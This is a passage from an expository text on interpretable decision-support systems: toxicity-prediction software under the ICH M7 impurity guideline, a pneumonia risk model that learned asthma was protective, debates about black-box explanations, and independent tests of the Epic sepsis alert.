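| Term | When it applies to a claim |
|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can state the claim in the program's language, even if there are no arguments about it |
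| Supported | There is an argument for it, possibly one that uses contradictory information |
| Plausible | There is a consistent argument for it, though there may also be one against it |
| Probable | There is a consistent argument for it and none against it |
| Confirmed | It is probable, and there is also no consistent argument against any premise of the supporting argument |
| Certain | It is true by logic alone, whatever the data |

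On this scale, the claim that aniline causes cancer in guinea pigs would be "plausible", because there is a consistent argument on each side.

None of these definitions involves likelihood. Suppose one chemical has caused cancer in ten good animal studies, but there is a weak reason to doubt that the results apply to humans. The claim that it causes cancer in humans is only "plausible". A second chemical has never been studied but contains a suspicious fragment. The same claim about this chemical is "probable", because the program has no argument against it. Most toxicologists would be much more worried about the first chemical. Deleting knowledge from the database can even raise a claim from "plausible" to "probable".

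The terms are still useful to a reader who knows the definitions, since "probable" then means "we found a reason to worry and no reason not to". But Krause and colleagues called it an open question whether the six terms had "cognitive validity", meaning that the definitions match how people ordinarily use the words. If they don't match, people would misinterpret the terms. Krause and colleagues planned to test whether people could sort example arguments into consistent groups, and then whether people would label those groups with the same words. Parsons and McBurney confirm that the project later ran experiments on how people understood its terms.

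The doubt was justified even within toxicology. According to Parsons and McBurney, American guidelines allow scientists to call a chemical a "probable human carcinogen" based on animal studies alone, but only if the evidence from them is strong. In one of their examples, the StAR prototype gives the same label to a molecule without any study of people or animals, because the molecule contains an epoxide, a reactive three-sided ring, and has a logP that suggests the body would absorb it. A regulator who saw only the label could badly overestimate the evidence.

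### The vocabulary in use

LHASA built the results of StAR into its next program, DEREK for Windows. *Using Argumentation for Absolute Reasoning about the Potential Toxicity of Chemicals* (Judson, Marchant and Vessey, 2003) illustrates how the program handled several arguments about the same claim, arguments that undercut other arguments, and chains in which one conclusion supports the next. An undercutting argument might be that a species lacks the enzyme needed to activate a chemical.

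The current version, Derek Nexus, still matches alerts first and then reasons about how likely the harm is. *In Silico Identification of Multi-Target Ligands as Promising Hit Compounds* lists Derek Nexus's main verdicts, from most to least likely, as "certain", "probable", "plausible", "equivocal", "doubted", "improbable" and "impossible". It defines "plausible" as meaning that "the weight of evidence supports the proposition". This is stronger than in the 1993 scheme, where a "plausible" claim could have equally good arguments for and against it.

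Researchers interpret Derek Nexus's likelihood terms in different ways. *Biotransformation of common NSAIDs by Cunninghamella species and resulting metabolite toxicity* describes them as qualitative and non-numeric. *Evaluation of Pyrrole Heterocyclic Derivatives as Selective MAO-B Inhibitors and Neuroprotectors* converts them to percentages, with at least 70% for "probable", 30–69% for "plausible" and under 30% for "equivocal". *Development of a new quantitative structure–activity relationship model for predicting Ames mutagenicity* counts "equivocal" as positive to get a yes-or-no answer, while *Prioritization of Mycotoxins Based on Their Genotoxic Potential* puts it in a separate group. Two laboratories could therefore run the same software on the same chemical and report different findings, even though the software's arguments would be identical. This is a good reason to report the arguments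 along with the likelihood term.

### Impurities in medicines

Drug companies use Derek Nexus to assess impurities, the traces of raw materials and by-products that remain in a medicine after manufacture. Some impurities are mutagenic, meaning that they can alter DNA and so could cause cancer. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, covers mutagenic impurities in its M7 guideline, *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023). ICH adopted the first version in 2014.

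M7 covers a narrower question than StAR did, namely whether the chemical would cause mutations in bacteria. The standard laboratory test, the Ames test, uses bacteria that have lost the ability to make a nutrient they need. Researchers expose them to the chemical and count how many regain that ability through a mutation. Aniline does not cause mutations in this test. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes an impurity that quickly breaks down into aniline in water, and therefore places it in the class that needs no special control. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023), carcinogens that test negative in bacteria fall outside M7 because they don't cause cancer by reacting with DNA. Aniline, which was equivocal in StAR, is therefore a simple case under M7,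 but M7 has not settled whether it causes cancer.

The company must first search for existing laboratory data on each impurity. If there are none, it predicts the Ames test result from the chemical's structure. It then assigns the impurity to one of five classes.

| Class | What is known about the impurity | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causes mutations and cancer | Keeps it below a limit set for that chemical |
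| 2 | Causes mutations, with no data on cancer | Keeps it below a general limit |
| 3 | Has a structural alert unrelated to the drug's own structure, with no test data | Keeps it below the general limit or runs an Ames test |
| 4 | Shares its alert with the drug or a related chemical that has tested negative | Treats it as non-mutagenic |
| 5 | Has no alert, or has enough data to show that the alert is a false alarm | Treats it as non-mutagenic |

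For long-term treatment, the general limit is 1.5 micrograms a day. It comes from drawing a straight line down from the dose that gives half the animals tumours, the kind of extrapolation that Krause and colleagues distrusted. ICH uses the line because it is cautious, and calls the resulting risk of 1 in 100,000 "a highly hypothetical concept" that nobody should mistake for the actual risk. The line doesn't have to predict risk accurately to serve as a rule for how much of an impurity to allow.

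### Why M7 asks for two methods

Under M7, if the company has to predict the Ames result, it should use two complementary kinds of software. One applies rules written by experts, as Derek Nexus does, and the other uses statistical patterns in past test results, as Sarah Nexus does. Lhasa, the successor to LHASA UK, makes both programs. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, explain that people who write rules can draw on their understanding of how chemicals react and on confidential company data. A statistical program can find trends in large datasets that no expert has noticed.

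Amberg and colleagues tested the combination on 15,886 chemicals from drug companies' own collections. All of them already had Ames results, and the developers had not used most of them to build the software. Both methods gave a clear prediction for 10,083 of them.

| Expert rules | Statistical model | Chemicals | Share that caused mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |
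| Positive | Negative | 499 | 37.5% |
| Negative | Positive | 353 | 24.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |

These figures imply that about 1,670 of the 10,083 chemicals were mutagens. The expert rules alone flagged about 935 of them, or 56%. The statistical model flagged about 87 more, but also raised about 266 more false alarms. Both methods missed the remaining 650 or so. In an earlier test described by Parsons and McBurney, DEREK recognised 98% of 112 mutagens from a public American database. The two tests used different programs, but part of the difference in results probably arises because developers learn mostly from published chemicals and are less familiar with companies' new molecules.

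For a company whose impurity has just received two negative predictions, the 8.1% in the last row is more relevant than the 39% miss rate. A chemical of this kind with two clear negatives still has roughly a 1-in-12 chance of testing positive, which is in the same range as the rate at which repeated Ames tests disagree with one another.

It is also a mistake to give "equivocal" a fixed percentage, because when the expert rules gave an indeterminate result, 11.8% of the chemicals were mutagens if the statistical model was negative and 27.7% if it was positive. Amberg and colleagues pooled results from two suppliers' programs, so these figures are not for Derek Nexus alone.

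### When an expert overrules the software

M7 allows an expert to support or overturn a prediction, as long as they give a rationale. Two cases from Foster and colleagues show what this involves.

In one case, Derek Nexus found an *N*-methylol group, which can release formaldehyde, a chemical that reacts with DNA. It rated the chemical "equivocal" because there was evidence both for and against a hazard. Sarah Nexus predicted that the chemical was harmless, with a confidence score of 58%. Predictions with that score are right about three-quarters of the time. But the reviewers found that none of the past examples behind the prediction contained an *N*-methylol group, so the model had assessed only the rest of the molecule. They overruled the prediction and put the chemical in class 3, and its Ames result was positive.

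In another, the reviewers overruled Derek Nexus, which had raised an alert because the body might convert the chemical into an aromatic amine and then into something that damages DNA. According to the alert's notes, certain other groups on the molecule can prevent this. The molecule had a bromine atom that might have this effect, although it narrowly failed to meet the written exception. Sarah Nexus's examples included two close relatives of the expected amine, both of which had tested negative. The reviewers chose class 5, and the Ames result was negative.

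Both decisions depended on information that a score does not include. In the first case, the reviewers needed to know which examples the statistical model had used, and in the second, they needed the chemical reason for the rule. MYCIN could not have supplied such a reason because its rules came without justifications.

Foster and colleagues reviewed 17 chemicals with known Ames results that the organisers of a 2019 workshop had chosen because they expected them to be hard for the software to classify. When a positive result from either program was counted as positive, the software was right on 5, wrong on 9 and inconclusive on 3. After review, the experts were right on 11, wrong on 5 and undecided on 1. False alarms fell from 6 to 3, but the number of mutagens passed as harmless, the more dangerous mistake, fell only from 3 to 2. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers worked for Lhasa, which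 sells both programs. The results are encouraging for hard cases but provide little evidence about ordinary ones.

Larger studies come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Amberg and colleagues report that its experts reviewed 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017 and agreed with the software on 87%. They changed 4.2% of positive predictions to negative and 2.1% of negative ones to positive. Of the indeterminate predictions, they changed 61% to negative and 11% to positive, and left the rest unchanged. A later FDA study covered 1,002 impurities. According to Lhasa Limited's *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*, the experts in that study overturned 26% of all predictions, 24% of the positive ones and 4.6% of the negative ones. Derek Nexus had rated 24 of the impurities "equivocal", and the experts judged 10 of these positive and 7 negative and left 7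 unresolved.

These figures measure how often experts disagree with the software, but not how often they are right when they do. The share of positive predictions overturned is nearly six times higher in the later study, so it must depend heavily on which impurities are under review and how the reviewers combine the programs' outputs. Experts consistently remove many more alarms than they add. A likely reason is that M7 counts an alarm from either program, which produces many false ones. Cost is a less likely reason because, although companies must pay to test or control a class 3 impurity, these were the regulator's own experts. In the later study, the most common reasons for overturning a prediction were that the alert appeared in a different chemical setting in the past examples, or that those examples contained some other harmful group.

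It is less clear that two experts would reach the same answer. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop* explains that organisers held a workshop in 2016 because there was too little scientific agreement on how to make these judgements. Lhasa has since built a tool that suggests standard arguments to the reviewer. In *Assessing the utility of common arguments used in expert review*, Cayley, Foster and colleagues found that a fairly small number of arguments could accurately resolve many conflicts between the two programs. Suggesting arguments should make reviews faster and more consistent, but it could also weaken them, because an expert who accepts an argument without checking it adds nothing to the prediction.

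The wording sent to a regulator may not show whether that has happened. Lhasa Limited's *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023) give a sample conclusion for a simple case, which states that both programs made strong positive predictions based on the same fragment and that "there is no reason to doubt these predictions". A reviewer could sign this whether or not they had examined the predictions carefully. The slides also describe expert review as essential for every impurity, whereas ICH asks for it only "if warranted".

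### The guideline today

ICH adopted the second revision of M7 in April 2023, and EMA's answers to common questions took effect that September. The answers clarify that a chemist's finding nothing worrying in an impurity's structure isn't enough to put it in class 5. If one of the programs reports that the molecule is too unfamiliar for a reliable prediction, the impurity needs further assessment before it can go into that class. That assessment could compare the impurity with similar chemicals that have Ames results, examine whether it could react with DNA, or use another program of the same type.

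ICH has since begun another revision. *ICH announces new topics, draft guidelines for consultation* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that ICH had adopted a new concept paper on mutagenic impurities. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a plan for an addendum on *N*-nitrosamines, to be published as M7(R3). Many of these chemicals are such potent carcinogens that the general limit of 1.5 micrograms may be far too high. A structural alert is little help here, because the company already knows that the chemical belongs to a dangerous group and needs to know how much of it is safe. The current guideline recommends setting a limit case by case, using data on closely related chemicals where they exist, which again raises the problem of estimating risk at low doses.

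### Why review is easier here than at the bedside

An expert reviewing an impurity has time to search the literature and consult a chemist, and the regulator can then repeat the work, whereas a doctor with a minute to spare has to do all the checking herself. FDA staff who doubt a company's assessment, for example because it contradicts the software without explanation, can send it to a specialist computing group, which may rerun the predictions and look for further test data. Amberg and colleagues report that the group received 217 such requests in 2016, covering 473 chemicals.

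Companies should rerun the predictions before they first apply to sell the drug, in case the software has improved. EMA also recommends that they submit a table with each impurity's structure, both predictions, any Ames result, the final class and the supporting evidence, and suggests that they note the software version. In Boston, by contrast, investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had changed in the lead-screening alert.

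The most important difference is that a laboratory test can often settle the disagreement. A properly conducted negative Ames test overrules any concern based on structure. A company that doesn't want to run the test can keep the impurity below the limit instead, so it has a safe option even if the disagreement is never resolved. The doctor in the metformin case could similarly order a blood test and wait for the result, but a doctor treating sepsis usually can't wait.

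The test has weaknesses too. Foster and colleagues excluded three more chemicals from their count because they were acid halides, which can react with a common laboratory solvent to produce a mutagen. A positive result may then come from that reaction, so a reviewer has to know how the laboratory ran the test before trusting the result.

The larger gap is that companies mostly test impurities that a program has flagged. If both programs find nothing, M7 recommends no further testing, at least when patients would take no more than 1 milligram of the impurity a day. Testing can therefore correct a false alarm, but a mutagen that both programs miss may go into the medicine untested. Amberg and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern of testing may have biased their data, so the true share of mutagens among compounds that neither program flags could differ from 8.1%.

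## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read and correct

Specialists wrote the rules in MYCIN and the alerts in Derek Nexus, so a reviewer who doubted one could ask its author why it was there. A model that learns from patient records has no such author, and it picks up whatever patterns predict the outcome, including some that would be dangerous to act on. Researchers in Pittsburgh noticed a dangerous pattern in their model in the 1990s, before any doctor had used the model.

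### What the hospital records taught the models

The project aimed to help doctors decide which patients with pneumonia needed hospital care and which could safely recover at home, where treatment is cheaper and more comfortable. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients from 78 American hospitals and tested them on another 4,352. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, as about 11% did. They could use 46 facts recorded around the time of admission, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma.

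One of the eight methods learned if-then rules from the data. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a rule that classes patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen is above a certain level. The method also learned that people with asthma were less likely than other patients to die of pneumonia, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

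This was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without it, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients with asthma who needed that care. The 1997 paper does not mention the rule, which is known from a later account by Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project. He and his colleagues give no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care, but the explanation is medically plausible.

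The project had also trained neural networks, which pass the facts through layers of weighted sums. The one in the 1997 study had about 600 weights, and nobody could tell from them what it had learned. The researchers assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

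The team therefore decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

### Why a test on more patients could not reveal the danger

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and that 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%. It passes when researchers test it on patients held back from training, because those patients received the same care at the same hospitals and about 5% of them died too. A model that predicted 20%, the figure a doctor needs when deciding whether to send someone home, would appear badly wrong. Correcting the asthma error therefore lowers the model's measured accuracy,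 and more records from the same hospitals would not change that.

The 1997 paper states the assumption behind the project, that a hospital patient with a very low chance of dying would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This is probably true of most people with mild pneumonia. Testing it directly would mean sending patients home at random, which Cooper and colleagues ruled out as unethical. They suggested a trial in which only some doctors would have the model's advice. As people who put validation before explanation would point out, such a trial could have exposed the asthma problem without anyone reading the model, but possibly only after some patients had come to harm.

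A later dataset did include people treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), the best neural network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, of whom five (1.3%) died or became severely ill. Doctors had sent home only 280, of whom five (1.8%) died or became severely ill. However, 132 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Subject to that uncertainty, the network seems both safer and cheaper, and the paper estimates possible savings of almost $1.5 billion a year.

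### A model made of curves

By 2015, Caruana and his colleagues had a type of model that they thought would remove the need to choose between accuracy and readability. It was an extension of the generalized additive model, which statisticians had invented in the 1980s. Such a model gives each fact about the patient its own curve and adds up the values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The extended version also has terms for some pairs of facts:

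ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is the baseline, xⱼ is a fact such as age, fⱼ is the curve for that fact, and fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of facts. The left-hand side is the log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added while p stays between 0 and 1.

The training program fits the single curves first, building each from many small decision trees. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining errors. The pneumonia model included ten pairs, bringing the total to 56 terms. The program also repeats the training on 100 random samples of the patients and uses the spread of the results to calculate error bars for each curve.

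On the screen, the age curve plots a risk score against age. Positive scores raise the predicted risk and negative ones lower it. The score stays at about −0.27 until age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A yes-or-no factor such as asthma has only two points. A pair of factors appears as a coloured map, and the map for age and cancer shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients.

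The example below uses three terms to predict the risk for a 45-year-old woman who has asthma but not cancer. The baseline and the score for age come from the 2015 paper, and the other scores are invented.

| | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Age 45 and no cancer | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
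| Total | −2.87 | −2.57 | −1.97 |
| Risk of death, 1 / (1 + e^−total) | 5.4% | 7.1% | 12.2% |

A hospital that treated patients at home when their predicted risk was below 6% would send her home if it used the original model and admit her if it used either edited version. To make the edit, a doctor opens the graph for asthma and either deletes it or moves the point for "yes" above zero. The other terms do not change. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the average prediction.

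Deciding where to move the point is harder. The doctor cannot get the +0.60 from the records, because every patient in them was in hospital. It has to be estimated from other evidence, so the corrected term is much like one of MYCIN's rules, with a number that depends on an expert's judgement.

### How accurate was it?

Caruana and colleagues compared methods by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The researchers also trained models on data from almost 200,000 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

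| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (each corrects earlier ones) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model with pairs came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on returns to hospital. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk abstract, reports that it was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. The competing models were strong in 2015, though newer methods have since overtaken some of them.

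The pneumonia scores are so close that their order means little. In the 1997 study, the eight models' error rates among patients they predicted would survive were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and one of the other models.

The 1990s team may also have given up less accuracy than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues mention a dataset on which the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2005 that logistic regression had scored 0.83 when trained on half as many patients, and they suggested that the way it selected variables may have caused the drop to 0.77. They also reported that the learned rules scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network.

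### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws on results like these in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) to argue that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and blood pressure. Being able to read a model can also help people make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but understanding the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly.

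In a similar example, the pneumonia model's heart rate curve had a strange shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had stored both normal and missing values as zero.

Rudin's second argument is that every post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if one matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, so the simpler model could predict the scores well and still misdescribe how COMPAS calculates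 them. On data from Florida, three readable rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 130 or more inputs.

She also points out that people have to combine a model's output with what they know from other sources. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it properly.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it requires the comparison without deciding in advance how much accuracy is worth giving up for readability. She admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies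 may struggle to make money from a model that fits on an index card.

Her claim that she has never worked on a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box is weaker evidence, because it is based on one researcher's projects.

### SHAP and other explanations after the fact

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, is one of the most widely used post-hoc methods. It divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction among the facts about that patient. To find the share for asthma, it compares predictions with and without that fact for every possible combination of the other facts, and averages the differences. With 46 facts there are about 35 trillion combinations, so programs usually have to estimate the answer. To leave a fact out, they often substitute values from other patients, which can create impossible people, such as someone who has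 asthma but no diseases. The shares can also hide interactions. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but add 10 percentage points of risk together. SHAP assigns 5 points to each, as it would if each drug added 5 points by itself. But stopping one drug would remove 10 points in the first case and 5 in the second. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, criticise SHAP for missing complex interactions and offering no formal guarantees, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) warns that its results may not match the model's actual reasoning.

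Even so, SHAP would probably have exposed the asthma problem. If the neural network had learned the pattern, a chart of SHAP values for patients with asthma would have shown asthma lowering their predicted risk, and a doctor would have objected. Rudin makes a similar concession about a network that read chest X-rays. It had learned to use the word "portable", which identified the type of X-ray machine, and she thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. The additive model's advantage is that doctors inspect the same curves that produce the prediction and can change them directly.

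An explanation of one prediction can be true without reproducing the entire model, so Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also goes too far. Sonna and Grastien use abductive explanations, which give a smallest set of facts that guarantees the prediction. For example, "under 50, asthma, normal temperature" would mean that the model classes every patient with those three features as low risk, whatever else is in the record. They use this method to check whether models for breast cancer, heart disease and mental health rely on the symptoms that doctors treat as decisive. Such explanations are faithful to the model by definition, but the model's reasoning may still be dangerous, as it would be in the asthma example.

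### What a doctor could miss in the curves

The asthma curve was easy to spot because doctors know that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia. The 2015 model also contained two suspicious patterns that the 1990s project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because such patients get treatment earlier or more intensively. Caruana and colleagues wanted to investigate before changing either term. These two patterns are better evidence than the asthma curve that a readable model is useful, because nobody was looking for them.

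But readers can only object to a curve if it conflicts with something they know. The predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might come from retirement, which can change people's activity or health insurance, and that the second might come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently. They say either jump could also be an accident of the data. A harmful pattern that looked medically sensible would be even harder to notice. For instance, the model predicts a lower risk for patients who have no result for a common kidney test, presumably because doctors didn't order it for people who looked healthy. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, the model would lower its predictions for sick patients too.

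Deleting the asthma curve may not fully remove the benefit of intensive care from the model, because the pneumonia data also include wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of diseases a patient has, all of which overlap with asthma. Some of the benefit may remain in those three curves. If a doctor instead removes asthma from the data and retrains the model, they may absorb even more of it, and she would no longer have an asthma curve in which to see the problem.

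For the same reason, a curve shows how risk varies with one fact when the model already contains all the others, not what would happen if somebody intervened. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a fact can change the curve's shape. The model for returns to hospital gives high scores to patients who have received large doses of chemotherapy drugs. This is more likely because the cancer is not responding to treatment than because the drugs cause the return, but a doctor has to work that out herself.

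With 4,456 terms, that model is also far too large for anyone to check completely. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient, so that a doctor sees the most important ones first. She can then review one prediction, but a harmful term that affects few patients might go unseen for years.

Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports the view that accuracy is not enough, but it does not show that adding expert editing would be enough, because the 2015 paper did not test whether doctors outside the team could find the faulty terms or correct them well.

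### Does the accuracy gap persist?

Recent results for tables of patient data are mixed. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, the successors to Caruana's model, were one of the two best methods for predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best for yes-or-no outcomes such as survival. The researchers compared interpretable methods only with each other, but they cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They also excluded datasets with too many missing values, so their results are less informative about hospital records.

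*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), however, reports that modern additive models often lag behind the best boosted trees and neural networks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many facts, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. A newer design, *XNNTab* (2025), matched black-box models on some datasets and fell slightly behind the best of them on another. A hospital with a few thousand patients may therefore lose no accuracy by choosing a readable model, but it should compare the alternatives on its own data.

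Some models that count as interpretable are hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the maps for pairs of facts are often so irregular that nobody can check them against expert knowledge. His alternative restricts each map to a single smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents a model built from readable rules but warns that those rules may still reflect bias or faulty measurements.

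Another approach is to show the doctor similar past patients. The 1997 study included a basic version that predicted each patient's risk from the 400 most similar cases. A doctor couldn't read 400 records during a consultation, but might notice from five or ten that all the patients with asthma had gone to intensive care.

The gap is much clearer for images and text. A single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, and the word "asthma" in a doctor's note means the opposite after "no history of". Adding up separate contributions works badly here, and the most accurate systems are large neural networks. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but argues that designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, for example by having a network compare parts of a new image with examples it has learned. A doctor could then see which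 example the network matched to a part of the image, but not why it matched them.

Hospitals can also convert images and notes into a table before giving them to the model. The model for returns to hospital used summaries of doctors' notes this way. Doctors can then read the final step, but if a neural network produced the table, a doctor who doubts an entry has to check the original note.

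## Sepsis alerts: relying on measured performance instead of explanation

Caruana wanted experts to read a model before any hospital used it, but hospitals have mostly adopted sepsis alerts because the alerts are supposed to be accurate. Prompt treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise early because its first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in milder illnesses. Epic Systems, which makes the record software that many American hospitals use, supplied its alert to hundreds of them. Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built its own alert, Sepsis Watch, and tested it on its own patients first.

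### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic released its model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a form of logistic regression, one of the readable methods from the pneumonia project. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

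In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the study covered 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and sent alerts on 18% of all patients.

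Of every 1,000 patients, about 66 developed sepsis. The model flagged 180 patients, but only 22 of them had sepsis, and it missed the other 44 cases. Clinicians had already acted on most of the 22. The model caught only about five patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Epic objected that Michigan had not tuned the model and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many people. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

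Epic's other and more important objection, reported in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, was that the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Such a model could score well by Epic's definition and still be of little use to a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis.

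### What hospitals could inspect

Epic denied that the model was secret. Its spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and that customers could read about the model's accuracy and training on a private website. However, a formula on an administrator's system is little help to a nurse who has just received an alert.

They had much less access to the evidence behind it. Epic built the model with data from three healthcare organisations it did not name. The Michigan researchers complained that sales of such models had led to confidential performance documents that no outside scientist had reviewed. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone published an independent test.

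The inputs that administrators could see included antibiotics. When a doctor orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis, the order itself may therefore raise the patient's score. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the alert will count as a correct prediction even though it gave the doctor no new information.

### Alerts that came after the doctor had acted

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this affected the model. They examined 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, using fewer of its scores each time.

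| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% |

The model did no better than guessing on the last measure. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the researchers suspect some of the model's data encode what clinicians already believe.

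That is probably only part of the explanation. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but nothing that doctors had ordered. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, presumably because the record contains less information early in a stay. If having less information lowered both models' AUCs equally, it accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost between the last two rows. The remaining 0.06 would come from its reliance on clinicians' orders.

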